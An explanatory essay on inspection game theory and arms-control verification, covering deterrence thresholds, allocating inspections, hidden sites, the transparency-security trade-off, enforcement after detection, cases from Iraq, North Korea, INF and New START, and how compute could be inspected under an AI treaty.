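McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, studied a zero-sum game in which an adversary hides illegal items across many locations, each with limited room. The items differ in how much damage they could do, the inspector's tools differ in how well they detect items, and neither side knows exactly what the other has. The inspector wants to find the items that would do the most damage, so it has to decide where to send each tool as well as how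 much to check.

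## How should inspections be divided among sites, including hidden ones?

The test ban game had only one kind of violation, worth 20 to the inspectee, so every month needed the same chance of a visit. A country with several sites may gain much more from cheating at one than at another, and it may not have declared all of them. An inspector with a limited number of visits has to choose which sites to visit.

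### A deterrence threshold for each site

Let g_i be the inspectee's gain from an undetected violation at site i, and d_i the chance that a visit there finds one. The deterrence threshold applies to each site separately, so the inspector has to visit site i with a probability of at least

p_i = g_i/(d_i(g_i + f)).

Full deterrence is possible only if each of these probabilities is at most 1 and they add up to no more than the average number of visits the inspector can make in a period.

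Suppose a country has three declared sites, where a violation would gain it 20, 10 and 5. The penalty f is 80, as before, and inspectors always detect a violation when they visit. The sites need monthly visit probabilities of 0.2, 0.111 and 0.059, which add up to about 0.37 visits a month, or between four and five a year.

Inspectors should visit the sites in different months. Suppose they save on travel by always going to the first site when they go to either of the others. They still visit each site with the required probability, but the inspectee can profit by cheating at all three sites at once. If any discovery cancels its gains and leaves it with a loss of 80, it gains 35 in the 80 per cent of months without a trip and loses 80 in the rest, for an average gain of 12. If the inspectors never visit two sites in the same month, they have a 37 per cent chance of catching at least one of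 the three violations, and the inspectee loses 7.5 on average.

### When there are too few visits

Deutsch and colleagues show that in equilibrium the inspector spreads its visits so that all the sites it inspects are equally attractive to a violator. If an inspector with only 0.2 visits a month used them to protect the first site fully, the inspectee would cheat at the second and gain 10. Let δ be the inspectee's expected gain at each inspected site. If visits never miss a violation, the inspector visits site i with probability (g_i − δ)/(g_i + f). It ignores any site where g_i is below δ, and it sets δ so that the probabilities add up to its budget.

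| Visits a month | First site (gain 20) | Second site (gain 10) | Third site (gain 5) | Inspectee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.179 | 0.087 | 0.034 | 2.1 |
| 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0 |

In every row except the last, the inspectee violates every month. A budget just short of the full amount therefore limits what the inspectee gains but doesn't stop it from cheating. If the inspector can't get more visits, the two sides could agree to close a site. Closing the second site would reduce the visits needed to 0.26 a month.

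An inspector that can announce its inspection rates can also steer the violation to the site where it does least harm. Suppose the inspector loses 100 from an undetected violation at the first site, 50 at the second and 25 at the third, and that detection reduces each loss by 60 per cent. With 0.21 visits a month and no announcement, the inspector loses about 41 on average. If it announces that it will visit only the first two sites, just often enough to make the third more attractive, the inspectee cheats at the third and the inspector loses 25. This plan would be hard to defend to a parliament because it deliberately leaves one site uninspected.

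This way of dividing visits also explains why Deutsch and colleagues found that extra inspection capacity can hurt the inspector. In their example with seven sites, the inspector's payoff drops when its budget passes 5 units and does not recover until 7.5. The same happens with our three sites if a violation at any of them gives the inspector a payoff of −100 when undetected and −40 when detected. With just under 0.1 visits a month, the inspectee cheats only at the first site, and the inspector's payoff is −94. With slightly more, the second site becomes equally attractive, and the inspectee splits its violations evenly between the two. Almost all the visits still go to the first site, so they catch half as many violations as before, and the payoff falls to −97. The inspector needs 0.2 visits a month to get back to −94.

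But this depends on violations doing equal harm at each site. Deutsch and colleagues show the drop with a simplified payoff that counts what inspections save but omits the basic damage a violation does at each site. If the losses are instead 100, 50 and 25, the same small increase in visits moves two-thirds of the violations to a site where they do half the damage, and the inspector's payoff rises from −94 to about −65. More inspections are therefore likely to backfire only if the next most tempting site is about as dangerous as the ones already under inspection.

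### Dividing inspections among states

An international agency has to divide its inspectors among states that each decide independently whether to cheat. If the gains of 20, 10 and 5 belong to three states with one site each, full deterrence still takes 0.37 visits a month. With a smaller budget, the agency should no longer make the three states equally tempted, because all three would cheat. It could instead deter the first state with 0.2 visits a month, or both of the others with 0.17.

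Either plan means inspecting some states more than others, which is awkward for a treaty that promises equal treatment. To deter all three states with equal inspection rates, the agency would have to visit each with probability 0.2 a month. That takes 0.6 visits a month in total, about 60 per cent more than unequal rates require. If the agency had only 0.37 visits a month and divided them equally, it would visit each state with probability 0.12. This would deter the two states with the smaller gains from cheating, but the one with the most to gain would cheat every month.

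Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, look for a rational way to divide inspections among sites, mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the treaty originally stressed objectivity, they use a formal model with many players and judge a plan mainly by whether it deters violations. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, find that fixing the distribution of inspection effort in advance can waste much of it.

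The waste depends partly on how the chance of detection rises with effort. Avenhaus and Kilgour show that the inspector should spread its effort over both inspectees if each extra unit of effort adds less to that chance than the one before, and concentrate on one inspectee, chosen at random, if each extra unit adds more.

When inspectors check samples of seals, it is better to spread the checks across plants. If ten of a plant's 1,000 seals are falsified, 259 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection and 130 checks give about 75 per cent. Checking 130 seals at each of two plants is therefore much better than checking 259 at one chosen at random, which gives only about a 48 per cent chance of detection at each. Concentrating inspectors may be better when they are searching for a tunnel. If a full team finds it 60 per cent of the time and half a team only 10 per cent, it is better to send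 the full team to one of two countries at random than to split it. Each country then faces a 30 per cent chance of discovery, although only one receives inspectors. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends this kind of model to more than two countries and to assigning staff to individual sites within them.

Choosing inspection sites at random still requires deciding whether to give each country or each site an equal chance. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) reports that the random selection of chemical plants under the convention depends partly on how many sites each country has declared, and that this rule has caused debate. Suppose one country has ten plants and another has a hundred. If both countries had the same chance of inspection, a plant in the first would be ten times as likely to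 be visited as a plant in the second, whereas giving every plant the same chance would send the second country ten times as many inspections on average.

Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified*, propose "differentiation without discrimination", in which the same method is applied to every state but inspections differ because the states' industries do. They map every route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, including diversion from declared plants, misuse of those plants, secret imports and hidden facilities. Experts grade each step for difficulty, time and cost, and the grades determine how attractive the route is. For an invented state with a large nuclear industry, their program found 2,060 routes. The weakness is that a route's attractiveness depends only on these three factors, even though a government with a nuclear-armed enemy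 next door may want a bomb much more than another with the same industry.

Listner and colleagues also calculate the detection probability needed to deter each route, using the same threshold, g/(g + f). They set it at 90 per cent for the most attractive route, the figure the IAEA has in the past considered sufficient at the most sensitive plants. The least attractive of the 21 routes they examine closely then needs 64 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent implies that the penalty for being caught is only a ninth of the gain from a successful violation. In the test ban example, the penalty is four times the gain and the threshold is 20 per cent. The IAEA's figure is therefore very cautious, unless governments want the bomb badly and have very little fear of the consequences of discovery.

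A compromise between equal treatment and deterrence is to guarantee every state a minimum rate of visits and distribute the rest according to incentives. If each of our three states had to receive at least one visit every ten months on average, the total would rise only from 0.37 to 0.41 visits a month.

### Sites the inspectee has not declared

This assumes that the inspector knows where the sites are. When inspectors gained the right to look for undeclared activities, they had to decide how much effort to divert from declared sites. In *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities*, Canty and Avenhaus (1996) derive a general solution that links the best inspection probability for each location to a subjective judgement of its importance.

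Suppose the country in the example also has a hidden site where a violation would gain it 20, and that a month's search finds the site one time in four. To reach the threshold of 0.2, the inspector has to search with probability 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. The hidden site takes more than twice as much effort as the three declared sites combined, and the total rises to 1.17 inspections a month.

If a search succeeds only one time in seven, the formula gives an impossible monthly search probability of 1.4. Even with a search every month, the inspectee gains 5.7 on average by cheating there. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to rise from 80 to 120, or searches would have to succeed at least one time in five.

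The calculation assumes one search a month and a violation that leaves nothing to find later. A secret plant that has to run for two months before it produces anything useful would face two searches. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding the plant would be 27 per cent, which is enough to deter. But the second search may well fail for the same reason as the first, for example because the plant is underground and both searches rely on satellite images.

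If the inspector can't deter cheating at a hidden site, visits to declared sites also become less valuable. If the inspectee cheats in only one place at a time and expects a payoff of 5.7 at the hidden site, the inspector only has to keep the declared sites from offering more than that. Visits beyond the 0.19 a month this takes achieve nothing. Deutsch and colleagues find the same in a second version of their seven-site example, where the inspector cannot cover two of the sites well enough. Full deterrence would have taken 122 units of effort, but with these limits any effort beyond 55 units is useless, and the inspectee still violates.

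Inspecting declared sites matters more if the hidden plant needs material from them. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching the diversion of fuel from a declared store and a one-in-seven chance of finding the secret plant that processes it. Neither chance alone is enough to deter cheating, but the chance that at least one check succeeds is about 23 per cent, which is above the threshold. To avoid both checks, a government would need a secret source of material as well as a secret plant.

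The difficulty is that nobody knows the real chance of finding a hidden site. In the case study by Listner and colleagues, the results depended heavily on this number, and they knew of no model for estimating it. They suggest four ways to start, each with obvious problems:

- Assume that a full set of search measures works as well as a full set of measures at declared plants, which they put at 90 per cent. There is hardly any way to check this.
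- Work out how likely each clue would be if a secret plant existed, and update the odds as clues arrive. This needs a prior estimate of the chance that the state is cheating, and fairness would require the same estimate for every state, which is hardly realistic.
- Count past successes and failures. There are few cases, and violations that nobody ever discovered are missing from the count.
- Estimate the errors at each stage of intelligence work, from planning to reporting, and combine them. Someone still has to estimate the error at each stage.

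They argue that some figure is better than none, because an agency without one cannot justify spending money on searches when it can calculate exactly what the same money would achieve at declared plants. This is reasonable, but a made-up figure could make a budget look more precise than it is. With a gain of 20 and a penalty of 80, the difference between one in four and one in seven determines whether deterrence is possible, and it seems unlikely that any estimate would be good enough to distinguish the two.

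It is also unclear whether an inspector should reveal how well it can search. McCann and Dahan find that in their game the inspector gains nothing by concealing its tools' capabilities. But their adversary has illegal items to hide in any case, so the result concerns where it hides them. When the aim is to prevent a violation, an inspector with a one-in-four chance of finding it should want the inspectee to know those odds, while one with a one-in-seven chance would prefer the inspectee to overestimate them.

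### Raising the chance of finding a hidden site

The IAEA's main tool for this is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary safeguards. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme showed that accounting for declared material was not enough. The protocol requires states to report on activities that ordinary safeguards mostly leave out, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. If a workshop makes more parts than the declared plants use, there may be another plant. The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of material released by secret nuclear work.

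The IAEA's director of safeguards has conceded that these powers do not guarantee that inspectors will discover all undeclared activities, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. In the running example, deterrence requires only a one-in-five chance of discovery, although a government that wanted a bomb badly enough would accept a much higher risk.

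A challenge inspection is one that a treaty member requests at a particular site it suspects, whether declared or not. It can reveal a hidden site only if the requesting government has a good idea where to look, the treaty's rules let the inspection go ahead, and the inspectors find evidence. If the chances of these are 60, 70 and 60 per cent respectively, the overall chance is about one in four. If the chance that the inspection goes ahead is only 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to about one in seven, and that change alone makes deterrence impossible in this example.

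The voting rule therefore matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, the requesting country must present evidence and win approval from 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's council, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Some of that evidence may be sensitive, so a government might keep a suspicion to itself rather than reveal how it learned of the site.

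There is good reason to ask for evidence, because suspicions about a site can be wrong. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* reports that in February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council images of decontamination trucks at a presumed chemical weapons site in Iraq. He offered them as proof that Iraq had such weapons and was deceiving the inspectors. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

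The test ban treaty also discourages weak requests with penalties. If the council turns a request down, the country that made it may have to pay for the preparations, and may lose its right to request inspections for a time or its eligibility for a council seat. In the month-long game, violations became more common as the inspector lost more from each wasted visit. A government that expects to be punished for a mistaken request will wait for stronger evidence, which gives a violator more time to hide the violation.

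## Why do rivals refuse inspections, and what happens after a violation is found?

In the models so far, inspectors learn only whether the inspectee has complied. In practice, a team that searches a missile base for banned weapons also sees how soldiers guard the base and what other weapons it holds. A government that does not intend to cheat may therefore still refuse inspections, because its rival could use this information in a war. The models also include a penalty, 80 in the running example, but do not specify who would impose it or whether they would want to.

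### Inspections that help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to limit their arms because the inspections that would prove compliance would also give the other side a military advantage. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of this money by agreeing on limits that left the balance of power unchanged. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do so, since a government could prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

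Their model has two states that dispute something they could divide, such as territory. The inspectee could arm itself, and the inspector wants to prevent this. Each period has the same steps:

1. The inspector either takes a costly action or offers the inspectee a settlement. The costly action can be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, and it ends the game.
2. The inspectee decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects the offer, conflict follows.
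3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay a cost k to try to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and both sides then know about the new arms at once.
4. If the attempt fails, the inspector detects it with a probability that is higher when the inspectee is open to monitoring.

Without a deal, the inspectee tries to arm and refuses monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that it refuses because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide its plans, since the inspector already expects it to arm.

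In a deal, the inspectee promises not to arm and the inspector offers it a better settlement in return. If the inspector can check the promise well enough with its own satellites and spies, the inspectee need not admit anyone. This kind of deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here τ is the chance that the inspector detects a failed attempt by its own means, and δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict. W is the inspectee's payoff once it has armed, and V is its payoff if the inspector catches and punishes it. The left-hand side is the largest reward the inspector can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating inspectee would lose it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

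If a state can't detect cheating well enough by its own means, its rival has to admit inspectors, and the deal must meet two requirements. The inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They must also not see so much that their government would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal, which is the security requirement. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give.

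The test ban game can show how this happens. Suppose that, without inspections, the inspector would be 50 units worse off attacking the inspectee than keeping the treaty. Each percentage point added to the chance of catching a violation also gives the inspector information that narrows this gap by 2. Above 25 per cent, the inspector would rather attack, so the inspectee cannot safely allow more. Deterrence requires at least 20 per cent, so both sides could accept anything from 20 to 25. If each point narrowed the gap by 4, the safe limit would be 12.5 per cent and no level would suit both sides.

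| Inspectee's gain from an undetected violation | Chance of detection needed | Safe limit of 25% | Safe limit of 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | Deal possible | Deal possible |
| 20 | 20% | Deal possible | No deal |
| 40 | 33% | No deal | No deal |

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With enough access, the inspecting state would notice any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. It would therefore risk nothing by signing, and both sides would save money for as long as the treaty lasted.

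This result depends on inspections costing nothing. Coe and Vaynman defend the assumption by arguing that inspectors usually cost far less than weapons or war. Their model also has no false alarms, although they think a modest rate would not change much. Without costs or false alarms, the inspector's dilemma disappears. They criticize earlier modellers, including Wittman, for taking imperfect monitoring for granted and so missing why governments do not simply allow more monitoring.

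The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. A ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium would require inspections of a few large plants, whereas a ban on making bombs from them could require inspections of many military bases. Inspections for the second ban would expose far more secrets for the same chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. The political system also matters, because a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has fewer secrets for inspectors to uncover.

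### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003. They choose these cases because the periods, weapons and states differ widely. For each case, they use government papers, memoirs and earlier histories to learn what policymakers believed about the temptation to cheat, their own ability to detect cheating, and the danger of letting inspectors in.

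Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because it would soon hear of a new one. Air and land forces were harder to check, since a country could quickly turn civilian factories and former conscripts to military use. Even the French admitted that inspectors had successfully checked these forces in defeated Germany, but Britain refused inspections at home. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise, in the Locarno Treaty, to help defend France against Germany.

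Talks on freezing US and Soviet nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side check the limits without inspectors. Satellites were not enough for the INF Treaty, because the missiles it covered were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". It later decided that it could not accept such inspections itself, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

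In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American officials proposed inspecting only one missile factory. They devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

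In Iraq, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassins. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites like these. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspectors' request would endanger the regime. American officials generally took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, but Iraq was not hiding any after 1996.

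### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

These cases show that governments feared exposure, but not how often that fear decided the outcome. The three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the arms races, not the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains. It is also hard to judge how serious the trade-off was without being influenced by the outcome, because governments that refuse a deal usually cite security.

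The INF talks illustrate the problem. Both the inspection plan and the Soviet leadership changed between the two rounds, as Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Vaynman has since given more weight to changes of leadership. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty caused by domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

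Other writers think rivals refuse limits because they want different things. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its adversaries want to upset it, which makes meaningful agreements impossible. Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments negotiate for advantage as well as for stability or disarmament. A government seeking advantage might reject a treaty simply because the limits favour its rival. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and that with good enough monitoring, neither side has to trust the other's intentions. This reply is persuasive only if the two sides can find limits that both prefer to an arms race, and there may be none if each side is confident of winning the race.

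Iraq also fits the theory less neatly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They argue that Iraq would have accepted inspections, however thorough, if these had not put the regime at risk. But for several years after 1991 Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, and by Coe and Vaynman's own account it planned to resume both after sanctions ended. Fear for Saddam's safety explains the later obstruction much better than the earlier concealment.

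### Inspections designed to reveal less

Negotiators can alter the trade-off by changing what inspectors see. Under managed access, the host may cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as it gives them another way to check compliance. An information barrier is a device that takes a detailed measurement but shows inspectors only whether the item passes. The INF factory sensor followed a similar principle. In the running example, halving the military value of what inspectors learn would raise the safe limit from 12.5 to 25 per cent, making possible a treaty that needed 20 per cent.

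These methods create a new trust problem. The host has to be sure that the device does not secretly record more than it displays, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not tampered with it. Under managed access, the equipment that the host covers might itself be the violation. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state has complied. But the third party has to be impartial and able to keep spies out, and the UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep them out.

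Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks that researchers could reduce the secrecy problems of inspecting AI chips to a level that governments have accepted before. Baker points out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

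### "After detection, what?"

Even a government that accepts inspections may cheat if it expects no serious response. The American strategist Fred Iklé examined this problem in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and in a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The article's main argument, as quoted by Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, is that a violator weighs what will happen after detection, not just the chance of detection. A violator that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" will not be deterred by even an excellent inspection system.

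Let r be the chance that someone imposes the penalty after inspectors find a violation. If nobody does, the violator keeps its gain. The condition for deterrence then becomes

p × d × r ≥ g/(g + f).

In the running example, the threshold is 0.2. If the inspectee expects a penalty for only half of detected violations, the chance of detection has to be 0.4 to deter it. If it expects a penalty for less than a fifth of them, even certain detection will not deter it. A government could therefore spend heavily on inspectors and satellites and still fail to deter a violation, because the inspectee doubts that it will act on what it finds.

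Iklé distinguished restorative military measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than it would have been without the treaty. Resuming tests after the other side has tested is a restorative measure. He thought restorative measures would deter poorly, because a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". The formula gives the same result, because if the violator ends up no worse off than if it had complied, f is 0 and the threshold is 1, so any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile.

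Restorative measures can still deter a violator that values the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when a deal involves no inspectors, the worst punishment the other side can credibly threaten is to act as it would have without the deal. The violator then loses whatever the treaty was worth to it. The next table applies this to the running example, where the gain from cheating is 20.

| Response to a detected violation | Inspectee's loss (f) | Chance of detection needed |
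|---|---|---|
| The old balance returns, and the inspectee is no worse off than under the treaty | 0 | 100% |
| The treaty ends, and the inspectee valued it at 5 | 5 | 80% |
| The treaty ends, and the inspectee valued it at 20 | 20 | 50% |
| A punishment that is certain | 80 | 20% |
| A punishment that follows half the time | 80 | 40% |

Game theorists call a threat credible if the party making it would be better off carrying it out after a violation than doing nothing. Suppose an inspector has detected a test that lowers its payoff by 40. Punishing the inspectee would lower that payoff by another 30, through weapons spending and the risk of war, and would prevent only 20 of the harm from the test. The inspector would end up at −50 if it responded and −40 if it did nothing, so it would do nothing. An inspectee that understood this would ignore the threat. This problem arises in any treaty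 without an outside enforcer, which is the kind Wittman studied.

Responding can become worthwhile if other governments are watching. If punishing this violator would also deter later violations, and preventing those is worth 15 to the inspector, its payoff from responding would be −35, enough to make responding worthwhile. But when a treaty has many members, most of them can leave the response to others. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. The members most threatened by a violation may have to bear nearly all the burden of responding.

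Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better against cautious governments than adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because the injured country might have more important business with the violator and the public would soon forget. To deter violations, he thought, a country had to be visibly willing to make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and accepting a more dangerous arms race. He doubted that democracies would do this.

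Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more ways to respond but few successes. Treaties had their own bodies for handling disputes, and the UN Security Council could impose sanctions or authorize force. But governments first had to believe the accusation, and the United States had sometimes failed to convince even its allies, as with its 1980s claims that the Soviets had used toxins in Asia. Some restorative measures were also no longer available. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating.

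### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb before 1991, while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Outsiders learned how close only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In an unusually strong response, the UN demanded that Iraq disarm, sent in inspectors and kept sanctions in place. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

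The penalties may have given Saddam little reason to comply, because a penalty deters only if a government can avoid it by complying. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq, seven years after the programmes had stopped. If Saddam expected this hostility whatever he did, cheating added almost nothing to the penalty he faced. The invasion was also an extremely damaging false alarm. Coe and Vaynman argue that full access would have prevented it, because American investigators later established that Iraq had no such weapons. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, where the old government could no longer keep them out of the palaces.

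Inspectors found evidence of a violation in North Korea early, but the response still failed. In 1992, IAEA measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci believed sanctions helped bring North Korea to a settlement. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

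The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) lists six sets of commitments that North Korea violated between 1992 and 2009, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Agreed Framework and several Security Council resolutions. Better detection would have helped little after 1992, because other governments already strongly suspected violations. Of the possible responses, they had the most reason to avoid war, because North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. North Korea's leaders could see this too, so they had reason to doubt that other governments would attack.

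### The INF Treaty dispute

The INF Treaty's inspections ended after 13 years, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it later suspected Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. According to Russia Matters, a website run by Harvard's Belfer Center, State Department reports from 2014 to 2017 all found Russia in violation. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The dispute ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew and the treaty lapsed.

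Withdrawing from the treaty was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, since it freed the United States to build the same kind of missile as Russia. It could have deterred Russia only if Moscow valued the treaty more than the missile, and by then Moscow probably did not. Russia Matters attributes the missile partly to new technologies and to a shift in Europe's military balance towards NATO after the Cold War, both of which made the treaty's limits less attractive to Russia. The United States also took five years to withdraw after first publicly finding a violation, while Russia developed and deployed the missile.

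In an earlier dispute that ended better, the United States discovered in 1983 that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. By then the Soviet government wanted further arms agreements, which Washington could withhold. But Gorbachev had also taken over in the meantime, which fits Roberts's observation that governments have rarely restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating country.

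### New START after the inspections stopped

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

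This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument almost exactly, because the inspections had not become more intrusive but Russia now had more reason to fear what its rival might do with the information. Putin may also have been using the treaty to bargain. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he made resumption conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine and on British and French participation in arms talks. A purely military concern about inspectors would not explain the demand that Britain and France take part.

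Russia promised to keep to the limits, and the United States had to check this without inspections or Russian data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that successive State Department reports found no large-scale activity above the limits. The report on 2024 added that Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so the loss of inspections mattered most for the warhead limit, where the doubts arose. A small excess would have made little military difference, but the same number of hidden weapons would matter enormously under a treaty that banned them.

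The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and blocking Russian inspections, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires*. But it kept to the treaty's limits. Thomas Wright, a former National Security Council official, told RFE/RL that this was a "zombie extension" and criticized Washington for observing the limits on those terms. The alternative was to threaten to exceed them, which would have released Russia from its own promise to observe them. As long as American officials thought Russia was roughly keeping that promise, carrying out the threat would probably have hurt the United States more than it helped.

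The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but by January he was saying "if it expires, it expires" and promising a better agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Some American analysts no longer trusted the count. Schneider (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, suggests that Russia has used the absence of inspections since March 2020 to load more warheads onto its missiles, and that it may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates allow. The State Department's findings do not support a deployed excess that large, but without inspections Russia could not easily prove him wrong, even if it had kept to the limits.

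## What would inspectors of an AI treaty check, and how sure could they be?

As of late November 2026, no known treaty lets one country inspect another's AI development. The White House accord that American AI companies signed in September is voluntary. That month the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on plans for a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders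 agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* think the two governments might agree to notify each other of incidents, but don't expect them to discuss comprehensive rules for AI. A notification channel relies on each side to report its own accidents, so silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that a government is hiding something.

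### Why count chips?

An AI treaty could limit the computation used to train a model, require safety tests before release, or ban some kinds of model altogether. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper published without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that to check any of these rules, inspectors would first have to establish which models, data and code a developer had really used.

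Most proposals would have inspectors check compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. A few firms make the best AI chips, and a leading model takes thousands of them. Baker and colleagues compare compute with the other things a developer needs: algorithms and training data take up almost no space, electricity has countless other uses, and AI researchers can work on many things. AI chips are specialized and bulky, so inspectors can account for them without inspecting much else.

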